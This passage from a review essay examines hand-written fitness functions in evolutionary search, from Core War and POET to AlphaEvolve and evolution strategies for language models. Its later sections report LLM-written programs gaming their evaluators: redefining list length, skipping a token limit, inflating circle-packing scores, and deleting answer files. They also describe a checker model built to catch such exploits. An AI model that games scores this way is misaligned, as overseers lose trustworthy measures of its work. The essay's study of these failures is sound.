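In the main experiment, each of 96 runs started from a different human-written warrior and evolved a new one to beat it, then another to beat both, and so on. To measure generality, Kumar and colleagues had the champions of each round fight duels against 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds defeated or tied with a larger share of them, and one champion reached 84.5 per cent. Champions from separate runs also came to perform more alike, although their code remained just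 as varied.

That champion is a hand-picked example, so it can't fairly be compared with the 27.9 per cent average. Later rounds also had more search behind them, because each could start from all the earlier champions. Some of the gain in generality may therefore come from longer search and not from the growing list of opponents. Generality also rose in runs where each new warrior faced only the previous champion, so a long list isn't essential. A longer list did reduce cycling. With ten previous champions as opponents instead of one, the number of trios in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a fell by 77 per cent.

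### Goals that change during a run

A designer can also vary agents' goals, as Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon did in 2005 with simulated networks. For example, a logic circuit with two pairs of inputs might first have to report whether the inputs differ in both pairs, then whether they differ in at least one pair, with the goal continuing to switch between the two. Both goals need the same two comparisons and differ only in how the circuit must combine the results.

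*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* summarizes the results of such simulations. Under a constant goal, the networks usually evolve without modules, which are separate parts for each sub-task. Even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that raise its fitness and destroy the modules. When the goal changes but keeps the same sub-tasks, the networks evolve a module for each sub-task and need only some quick rewiring between modules to adapt to a new goal. Evolution can also be much faster than under a constant goal. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced both effects in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

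This is not yet generality in the sense of doing well in new conditions. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* points out that a population in these experiments still needs genetic changes each time the goal changes. The modular circuit that computes whether both pairs differ would fail the other task until a mutation rewired it. Changing the goals produced populations that adapt quickly. This would help a designer who can keep evolving the agents, but not one who has to send a finished robot into a new building.

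Not every kind of change produces modules. The targets also alternated in the host-parasite simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, but modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the traits took part in the contest.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested whether evolving under changing targets prepares a population for new ones. They evolved networks of genes that regulate one another and turn a starting pattern of gene activity into an adult form. Fitness was the similarity of that form to the current target. The targets were three of a family of eight insect-like forms, which combined the same parts, such as antennae and forewings, in different ways. They then started the evolved networks from random gene activity and recorded which forms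 the networks tended to produce.

| Generations before the target changed | Forms that the evolved networks produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise, which matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

No rate of change led to networks that produced the whole family. At a moderate rate, the networks at first got better at both the old targets and the whole family. Then they kept improving on the old targets but got worse on the rest, the standard pattern of overfitting. Adding random noise to the targets delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

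The remedy that worked fully was to add a penalty for every connection in the network to the fitness function. This gave networks with few connections an advantage, and evolution arrived at networks that produced all eight forms. The penalty had to be the right size, since too large a penalty stopped the networks from learning anything. Kouvaris and colleagues regard it as a counterpart of the burden that real organisms bear in maintaining their genetic machinery. In the simulation, though, somebody had added it to a hand-written fitness function, and it suited a family of forms made of separate parts.

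That result counts against blaming the test conditions alone. More examples would have helped, but a better score also helped. Many networks fit the three examples equally well but differ on the other five, so something has to favour the networks that fit all eight.

### Walkers and terrains that evolve together

If a designer doesn't know which conditions to use, a program can generate them. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) introduced a method that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. Each agent is a neural network that controls a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. The method starts with one network on level ground, then repeats three steps.

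1. Make altered copies of the courses on which an agent already does well. Discard those that are too easy or too hard for the present agents, and give priority to the most unusual of the rest.
2. Train each agent further on its own course.
3. Try the agents on one another's courses, and replace an agent if one from elsewhere does better.

The reward was hand-written and the same on every course. It gave points for moving forward, deducted small amounts for tilting the body and using force, and deducted 100 for falling. A score of 230 at the end of the course counted as a solution.

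To find out whether training on other courses along the way mattered, the experimenters used the same optimiser to train new agents directly on individual courses that POET had created and solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps. These agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, which avoids the penalty for falling. In a stronger comparison, the experimenters trained agents on a series of steadily harder courses leading to the target, with as much computation as POET had used. These agents often reached the easiest of the targets but fell well short of the hard ones.

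Some agents trained with this reward stood at the edge of a gap, but others crossed it with the same reward after practising elsewhere, so the reward was therefore good enough. Getting stuck at the edge resembles the deception in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, but POET dealt with it by varying the environment while keeping the same reward.

The comparison has the same weakness as the one with Picbreeder. The direct method had its targets set for it, and they were courses that POET had already solved. The paper acknowledges that methods without a preset target are hard to compare in any other way. The comparison also gives little information about how general the agents are. Each agent trained on one course at a time and was scored on that course, so the variety is in the collection as a whole. An agent may have inherited skills from several courses, but these tests did not measure how it would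 do on a new one. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says that the original method's potential was hard to establish because the walking domain was limited and there was no general measure of progress.

### The cost of a wider range

Scoring each agent in k environments takes k times as much computation as scoring it in one. In the T-maze, testing all controllers in all 180 conditions gave the most accurate scores but left time for only 110 generations, and 19 of the 20 runs failed. Three runs of POET took about ten days each on 256 processor cores to evolve a simple simulated walker.

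The extra evaluations that broader testing requires are sometimes pointless. In *The Factory Must Grow*, Reid, Miralavy and colleagues (2021) studied conveyor belts in the video game Factorio and distinguished between searching for the best layout for one site and searching for a method that can lay out sites it has never seen. The second search may need far more evaluations because it has to learn from many examples, and an engineer with only one factory to build has no use for the result.

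A general agent may also do worse in any one place than an agent bred for that place. In Core War, 89.1 per cent of the human warriors lost outright to at least one specialist, while 80.1 per cent lost to the displayed generalist. A user who knew the opponent in advance would do better to pick from the specialists. The networks whose targets changed every two generations are a more extreme case, since they settled on a form that was the best compromise between the targets but matched none of them exactly.

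### Someone still chooses the conditions

None of these methods removes the designer's judgement. People decided that POET's courses could have gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, so its walkers might meet a higher stump but never ice. People also chose the family of insect-like forms and the sizes of the arena in which robots looked for balls. Karimpanal's complaint that such choices are often arbitrary applies to all of them, and a poor choice can hurt performance, as the drop from 2.13 balls to 0.74 shows.

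Even with an agreed list of conditions, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose one robot scores 10 in offices and 0 in warehouses, while another scores 6 in both. If the tests are half offices and half warehouses, the specialist averages 5 and the generalist wins with 6. If 70 per cent of the tests are in offices, the specialist averages 7 and wins, although the robots and the fitness function are the same. The definition of G(x) includes this choice, because its average depends on how likely each environment is. The designer can count the environments if the robot will work in known places, but nobody has a full list for a robot that has to cope with whatever comes up.

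## The view that hand-written scores work if the evaluator is sound

A designer can reverse the result of the office-heavy test by changing one line of the hand-written fitness function so that it rewards generality. If the function scores each robot by the lower of its two results instead of their average, the generalist beats the office specialist by 6 to 0, whatever the mix of tests.

The main argument for hand-written fitness functions is that people can inspect and correct them. The function is usually a short piece of code, so people can read it, argue about what it rewards and compare the results with what they wanted. A simulated world with food and predators also rewards some abilities and ignores others, but its builder may have to run it for a long time to find out which. On this view, narrow or odd agents are a sign of a fault in one particular evaluator, the program that runs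 a candidate and returns its fitness, and the remedy is to write a better one.

### How much of the answer the score gives away

Fitness functions differ in how much the designer has to know about the solution beforehand. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveyed the functions roboticists had used to evolve controllers, mainly for real robots, and sorted them into seven classes on this basis.

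| Class | What the designer supplies | Prior knowledge of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The correct output for each of many inputs | Very high |
| Behavioural | Rewards for particular ways of acting | High |
| Functional incremental | A series of scores, from a simple skill up to the whole task | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Rewards for ways of acting mixed with rewards for results | Moderate |
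| Environmental incremental | Surroundings that become more difficult during the run | Moderate |
| Competitive | Rivals from the same population or another one | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Success or failure at the whole task | Very low |

A behavioural function for avoiding obstacles might reward robots for turning when their front sensors detect something close. The robots then learn to turn when those sensors fire, which is only the designer's idea of how to avoid obstacles. Nelson and colleagues think such functions mostly refine a strategy that a person already had in mind.

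Tailored functions leave more of the solution open. For a robot that has to find a light, the designer might reward both reaching the light and pointing towards it. Even a reward for getting closer contains an assumption about the solution, and that assumption failed in Lehman and Stanley's harder maze.

An aggregate fitness function requires the fewest assumptions about how a task should be done. If the task is to carry objects to a nest, it counts only the objects in the nest at the end. But evolution may never start with such a function, which roboticists call the bootstrap problem. Suppose that one random controller in 100,000 would deliver an object by luck. A population of 100 then has about a 0.1 per cent chance per generation of containing such a controller. Until one appears, every controller scores zero, so selection cannot favour one over another.

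The classes in between are mostly ways around this problem, and each has its own drawback. With a series of scores, the designer has to specify the intermediate steps as well as the goal, and for a hard task nobody may know those steps. Making the environment gradually harder restricts the search less. Competition raises the difficulty without any change to the function, because the opponents improve, but the robots must first be able to compete. Nelson and colleagues suggest using a tailored function until robots occasionally succeed, then switching to an aggregate one combined with competition.

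Robotics research up to 2008 gave this defence only modest support. Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common, and designers developed them by trial and error. The most complex evolved behaviours combined three or four basic skills, and nobody had shown that the method could produce complex controllers for generalised tasks. Three of the four projects that produced those behaviours used functions with relatively little built-in knowledge of the solution, while many projects on simple tasks used elaborate functions, so building in more knowledge had not led to more complex behaviour.

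### AlphaEvolve

Aggregate scores are easier to use when the search starts from candidates that already work a little. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 to evolve computer programs, starts its search from such candidates.

1. The user writes an evaluator, describes the problem and supplies a few simple programs.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs and passes them to a large language model, which writes altered versions.
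3. The evaluator runs each new program within a fixed time limit and returns its score.
4. The best of the new programs join the pool from which the system picks in the next round.

Random changes to a program's text would nearly always break it, but the language model's changes are usually valid code and can draw on the parent programs' logic and the user's advice. FunSearch, an earlier system, evolved single functions of up to about 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples.

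*DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) tested whether the score matters less when the source of variation is as capable as a language model, using AlphaEvolve's method on five tasks. In one version, the system chose the best programs to show the model but hid their scores. In another, it chose programs at random and showed their scores. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Best programs, scores shown | Best programs, scores hidden | Random programs, scores shown |
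|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Packing hexagons | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Symbolic regression | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Solving a differential equation | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Efficient convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Hiding the scores made little difference, but choosing parents at random lowered the result on every task. The evaluator therefore steers the search much as it does in an ordinary genetic algorithm, by deciding which candidates become parents. If it selects the wrong programs, the language model then imitates them.

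### Sixty-seven problems in mathematics

The broadest public trial of AlphaEvolve is in mathematics. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Most of the problems ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible, such as the densest packing of a set of shapes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8.

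The improvements were small. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right area could have found any one of them with a few months' work. But the team needed only a day or two per problem, even though they were not experts in many of these areas. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. They also published the failures, which makes the count more informative than a list of successes would be. They think the system is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of known methods, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

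Google also uses the system on engineering problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a 30 per cent cut in a DNA-sequencing model's errors in detecting genetic variants. It also reports that a neural network for planning power flow through electricity grids finds workable solutions in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. These are the company's own figures for projects it chose to publicise. In both cases, a single number could measure success.

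### One size or every size

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in two modes, which differ in what the score asks for.

In search mode, each evolved program searches for solutions to one version of a problem, such as packing exactly 11 shapes. The evaluator gives the program a time limit, perhaps 100 seconds, and starts it from the best packing found so far. The program's score is the quality of the best packing it finds. This uses a slow language model efficiently, because a single call can lead to millions of quick trials. The result is a good packing of 11 shapes and a chain of specialised programs, each of which improved on the previous one's packing. The programs are often hard to interpret, and the score doesn't measure whether they can pack 12 shapes.

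In generalizer mode, the program has to produce a construction for any size n, and the evaluator scores it over a range of sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode for Kakeya sets. In arithmetic modulo a prime number p there are only p numbers, so three-dimensional space has p³ points. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a complete line in every direction. The problem is to find how few points such a set can have. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the resulting sets, after adjusting for the size of the space. F(x) in the robot experiments is the same kind of average, taken over environments instead of primes.

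One of the resulting constructions works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and shows that a Kakeya set needs no more than

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. That is 53 of the 125 points for p = 5, 697 of 2,197 for p = 13, and 266,501 of about 1.03 million for p = 101. The gain over the best earlier bound is slight, since the two largest terms are the same. But the program works for infinitely many primes on which nobody ran it. For one of the constructions, Deep Think, another Google system, found an exact formula for the size and a proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check line by line.

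Generalizer mode also led to a new paper by Tao on the related Nikodym sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's construction in three dimensions used surfaces too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability, and found a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best.

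This is the clearest case of generality depending on what the score rewards. The same system, selecting programs by a fixed, hand-written score, produced narrow programs when the score covered one size and general ones when it covered many. The two modes also require different kinds of program, and the team chose the mode to suit the problem, so this is not a controlled experiment. But like the T-maze results, it counts against the claim that optimising a hand-written function inevitably reduces generality.

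A wide range of sizes doesn't remove every shortcut. When the team asked AlphaEvolve to reproduce a complicated published construction of Nikodym sets, it succeeded after a few hundred rounds, then slightly improved the score with tricks that happen to work well for small primes.

The range on which the evaluator scores programs also differs from the examples the language model sees. Georgiev and colleagues got programs that generalised better when they showed the model only earlier solutions for small n, which seemed to push it towards simpler ideas. They also got better results when a single run covered a family of related problems, such as different numbers of points in different dimensions.

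Narrow results can still lead to general knowledge if people study them. Constructions from search mode inspired another paper by Tao, on a different Kakeya problem. Quanta Magazine describes a similar case from October 2025, in which several mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of permutations that make a certain measure of complexity large. The program it wrote was about 50 lines long, but one mathematician noticed that it shrank to about five lines when the number of permuted items was a power of two. The permutations between such a pair formed a high-dimensional cube, which nobody had asked for or expected. A search with a fixed objective can evidently produce surprising results, although in this case a person had to recognise the surprise.

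### What the evaluator has to get right

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier, their word for the evaluator, strongly affects the search's performance and the quality of its results. A score that is correct in principle can still guide the search poorly. In one problem, the aim is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch, with minus infinity for impossible arrangements. But two arrangements with the same number get the same score, even if one is much closer to gaining another contact. A score based on the distances between cylinders distinguishes them, and using it made the search faster and more successful.

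The AlphaEvolve team found the system strongest on scores that change smoothly and can be improved in small steps, and less reliable on others. This is a mild form of the bootstrap problem, and the designer remedies it in a similar way, by adding information about what partial success looks like. On some problems, the search drifted towards trivial solutions until the team redesigned the verifier to avoid them. The verifier must also be free of loopholes, because AlphaEvolve sometimes found and used them.

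People can give a system a lot of knowledge even when its score is plain. For Nikodym sets in two dimensions over fields with q = p² elements, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The team then told it that sets leaving out about q^(3/2) points were possible, without saying how to build them. It immediately began to find sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full amount. The team reports that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. Nelson and colleagues' classification covers only the fitness function, so it would leave out knowledge that enters through the prompt.

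Noise can also weaken a score that measures the right thing. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The run tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best performance they thought possible. But the gains were smaller on the test data than on the validation data, which had guided the search. Kramár and colleagues think much of the early progress came from lucky random starting weights, much as robots scored in too few environments can win by luck. They reduced this effect by training each design several times.

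### Evolving the weights of a language model

AlphaEvolve leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Evolution strategies, the family of methods that began with Rechenberg, can adjust them, and some researchers claim that these methods find fewer loopholes in the score than the usual training method does. If they are right, the case for hand-written scores is stronger, because a slightly faulty score would do less harm under the right kind of search.

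Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained models with between half a billion and 8 billion weights in this way. In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy. It scores every copy on the training questions, then standardises the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If θ stands for the model's weights, ε_n for the noise in copy n and Z_n for its standardised score, the new weights are

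θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Z_n·ε_n

where N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. Since the Z_n average zero, the term after α equals the covariance between score and noise, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It therefore works much like the Price equation: a weight goes up if the copies in which it was higher tended to score better.

If all copies of the model get the same score, the model learns nothing from that round. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute a disagreement about population size largely to this effect. Training often needs a population of about 30 when answers are scored only as right or wrong, but it can work with a population of one when scores are finely graded.

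Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models. In the main task, Countdown, the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better version of GRPO and 17.9 for PPO.

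The claim about loopholes comes from a second task, in which they trained a model to give short answers. The score was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

For the prompt "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer is "Red", but any three characters get the same score. Models trained with GRPO therefore sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, unless the score also included a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies reached a similar score without this penalty and never produced nonsense.

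Qiu and colleagues explain the difference by what each method rewards. Evolution strategies improve the average score of many slightly different models, so a loophole is rewarded only if many of those models exploit it. Reinforcement learning adds randomness to each word or symbol as the model writes, which makes it easier to find a single rewarding trick by chance. This is plausible, but they say the mechanism still needs direct evidence. The observation comes from one model on one task, where a larger penalty also fixed the problem in GRPO. Evolutionary methods don't always avoid loopholes, either. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a method that evolves prompts instead of weights found loopholes at rates broadly similar to those of reinforcement learning.

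Attempts to repeat the results have focused on accuracy and what the models forget. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same code for evolution strategies on two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by about four percentage points or less. The two teams' Countdown results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights are shown below.

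| Accuracy on Countdown | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |

Most of the original advantage on this model therefore seems to have come from a weak result for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from differences in the two teams' versions of GRPO, their settings or how they measured accuracy. The laboratory behind the original paper has since made a more cautious claim about other tasks. Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026) describes the method as competitive with PPO and GRPO on mathematical reasoning.

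Abdi and colleagues also measured whether the Qwen model kept its older abilities while it trained on Countdown. Under evolution strategies, accuracy on Countdown levelled off after about 200 rounds, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting values as GRPO had.

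The Countdown score does not measure everyday reasoning, so selection did nothing to protect that ability from the random changes to the weights. The evaluator was sound, since a Countdown answer is either right or wrong, but this was not enough to preserve generality. GRPO used the same task without the same damage, so a narrow score does not always destroy generality.

The laboratory disputes the interpretation. *Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies* calls the effect "performance drift", because accuracy on the older tasks often recovers as training continues, and reports that reinforcement learning can cause it too. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) announces a way to reduce it. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions Abdi and colleagues' explanation. It argues that nobody has shown that the distance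 the weights move predicts forgetting in general, let alone causes it.

Abdi and colleagues did not test the claim about loopholes, which still appears to rest on the experiment with short answers.

### Answers that a program can check

Jiang and colleagues say these systems suit problems whose solutions are hard to produce but easy to evaluate. A computer can count the points in a Kakeya set, measure the gap between two cylinders or check whether an expression equals 950. For Kakeya sets, the full range of conditions is also known to be the primes, and a proof can cover all the ones nobody tried.

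An agent's general competence cannot be checked this way, because nobody can list all the environments that count towards its true performance, G(x), and proof is seldom available. According to Nelson and colleagues, it is difficult or impossible to tell a well-trained network from a poorly trained one except by testing it directly. The evaluator for a general agent therefore always tests only a sample of environments. Designers can improve the sample, but they cannot check it against the full range the way a mathematician can check a formula against every prime.

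AlphaEvolve's products are also programs and mathematical constructions, not agents acting in a world. A program that builds Kakeya sets receives a prime and returns a set, which has no effect on the next prime it receives. A robot that turns left at a junction changes what it sees next, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that no test included. Other agents may also react to it, as the warriors in Core War do. The mathematical results show that a person can write a score that rewards generality when the conditions are known and each answer can be checked. To do the same for an agent that has to handle unforeseen situations, the designer would need a sound evaluator, and nobody yet knows how to write one.

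## Do unexpected behaviours come from writing the score by hand?

Evaluators are often unsound even on narrow tasks, where the designer knows what a good result looks like. Karimpanal also complains that hand-written fitness functions often lead to behaviour that their designers neither expected nor wanted. There is plenty of evidence that this happens often. It is harder to show that writing the function by hand is the cause, because surprising behaviour can also come from a faulty simulator, the way the program mutates its candidates, or a good idea that nobody had thought of.

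Researchers mostly passed on stories of unexpected behaviour by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from 90 submissions, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They sort the accounts into four groups: wrong fitness functions, bugs that the search exposed, solutions better than the experimenter expected, and resemblances to biology. They think wrong fitness functions are probably the most common kind of surprise. But the collection can't show how often evolution goes wrong, because they had asked for surprising stories. Ordinary papers can't show this either, because they usually report only the final, successful experiment.

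### Jumpers that did not jump

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures, with bodies made of connected blocks, to jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test:

F₁ = max z_c(t)

where z_c(t) is the height of the centre of gravity at time t. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but now and then it also produced tall towers that never moved. The formula explains why. If a creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, a 7 cm jump raises it from 7.5 to 14.5 cm. A motionless column 29 cm tall gets the same score, and any taller column beats the jumper.

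Krcah then measured the block that was closest to the ground at the start:

F₂ = max z_b(t)

where b is that block. A tower that stands still now scores next to nothing. In the new runs, some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. Each one kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot, which was the block being measured, swung high into the air. Nothing in the scores gave this away, and it came to light only when someone watched the creatures move.

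Karl Sims had a similar problem in 1994, when he scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid bodies evolved that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. He solved the problem by giving each creature time to settle before the measurement began, and he didn't change the formula.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. In one evaluation, the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, a requirement that a human programmer would have taken for granted.

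In all these cases, the computer correctly calculated the score somebody had written, but that score did not measure what they wanted. These are clear examples of the fault Karimpanal describes.

### When the formula is not to blame

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller varies the pressure on the drums. The controller was supposed to stop the aircraft while putting little stress on it, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once.

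The winning controllers applied a force so large that the computer couldn't store its value, which rolled over to zero like a car's mileage counter passing 999,999. The simulator therefore recorded no stress. Low stress was sensible to reward, and the same fitness function would have rejected these controllers if the simulator had calculated the force correctly.

Unexpected behaviours can also come from the test conditions. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks that could learn during their lifetime which foods were poisonous. They randomly changed which foods were poisonous every generation, so no network could inherit the answer. Evolution still produced high-scoring networks that ignored most of what they sensed. The program had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could succeed by eating every second item. Randomising the order solved the problem without changing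 what the score rewarded. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless list this case under wrong fitness functions, so their category also includes faulty test conditions.

Other surprises come from the variation operators. Evolved programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing. Random changes to this code do no harm, so bloated programs have more offspring that still work. The useless code adds nothing to the score and slows the search badly. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a tiny fin with no apparent purpose. The fin was once a large block that had begun to get in the way, and mutation in his system could shrink a block but never delete it.

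Unexpected behaviour can also be a welcome and valid solution to a sound score. Cully's team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Replacing the fitness function with survival in a simulated world would prevent only the first kind of failure, and it could make simulator faults matter more. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors built up in the calculation of their motion and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. An agent that could move this way would be better at reaching food and escaping predators, so relaxed selection would favour it too. Using physical robots, as Karimpanal suggests, would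 avoid simulator faults but would have other drawbacks.

### Lists with a false length

Language models have made the candidates more capable, but loopholes remain. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. Loopholes were a frequent cause of failure. One participant reported that an evolved program had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length".

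AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but a program it writes can still make the evaluator miscount. These programs are written in Python, where an evaluator usually counts the items in a list by calling a standard length function. A program can define its own type of list, for which that function returns any number the program specifies. If the score depends on the count, it will be wrong even though the evaluator runs exactly as written. A designer who anticipates this can copy the items into an ordinary list before counting them.

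*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loophole in enough detail to measure its effect. As a language model processes a long prompt, it stores data about each token (a word or part of a word) in a memory called the key-value cache. Engineers discard part of this cache to save space. The team used OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve, to evolve a program that chooses which tokens to keep. Each program's fitness was how well the model performed on a set of long-text tasks after the program had discarded the rest.

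Each program ranked the tokens and was supposed to return the top k. In two runs, the language model that wrote the mutations dropped the few characters of code that cut the ranked list to k items. The resulting programs returned every token, and the evaluator did not check the number. Both scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache. When the team restored the cut and tested the two programs with 88 per cent of the cache to be discarded, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The team's best program that kept to the limit scored 84.6.

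The 27.0 may itself result from the loophole. Once a program keeps every token, its ranking no longer affects its score, so selection stops removing mutations that make the ranking worse.

The empty list and the full list result from almost the same mistake, made years apart. One evaluator did not check that the output contained everything in the input, and the other did not check that the output left something out. Counting the items would have been enough to catch both errors.

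### How one false score takes over

When one candidate exploits a loophole, the designer can't just ignore it, because the fitness function also decides which candidates reproduce. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) evolved programs that pack 26 circles into a unit square, scored by the sum of the radii. The best genuine packings score about 2.636, but in some runs the highest score was over 10 billion.

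Suppose one program with a score of 10 billion joins 24 legitimate ones that score 2.6 each. Under proportional selection, the chance of picking a legitimate program as a parent is about 6 in a billion per draw. The chance that at least one of the next 25 parents is legitimate is about one in 6 million.

Selection rules that ignore the size of the scores slow the takeover but do not prevent it. Ishibashi and colleagues' system divides its population into five subpopulations, called islands, of at most five programs each. It chooses a parent from the top fifth by score 70 per cent of the time. On a full island the top fifth is one program, so a single program that exploits a loophole can be the parent of 70 per cent of the new programs there. Its descendants usually inherit the loophole and displace the programs that do not use it. After every 50 programs, the system copies top scorers to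 neighbouring islands. A program without the loophole that improves from 2.60 to 2.63 can no longer become the top scorer.

Poudel and colleagues saw a legitimate program replaced in this way. In a longer run, the best program after 1,073 rounds scored 90.7 legitimately, close to the 91.2 of the best program in the whole study. By round 1,264, a program that kept every token had scored 95.6 and taken its place, and the search had discarded the legitimate program. The step that should have cut tokens was in a part of the code that a comment marked as off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce the marking.

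A loophole can also stop selection from working. In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the comparison then gave every program a perfect score. Because the scores were all the same, selection could no longer favour one program over another.

### A second model that reads the code

Ishibashi and colleagues added a checking agent, a second language model that reads each program's code after the evaluator has scored it and judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that fail this check cannot become parents. They tested the checker with two models for generating programs. The table gives averages over two runs, except for the last column, which gives the better run.

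| Model that wrote the programs | Checker | Programs per run | Share flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | on | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | on | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | off | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

When the stronger model also had access to a database of earlier attempts, the share flagged rose to 16.6 per cent. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the evaluator more often, so checking matters more as models improve. That is plausible but rests on one task and two models. The weaker model was also the checker in every run, so it checked its own output as well as the stronger model's. However, its runs without a checker produced no impossible scores, which suggests that it did find fewer loopholes.

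The checker did not raise the best valid score in any comparison. It used part of the fixed computing budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how often the checker wrongly flagged a program or missed one that cheated.

A line of arithmetic would have caught the crudest cases. The circles do not overlap, so their areas add up to at most 1, the area of the square. This means that π·Σr² ≤ 1, where r stands for each radius in turn. The sum of 26 numbers is never more than the square root of 26 times the sum of their squares, so

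Σr ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

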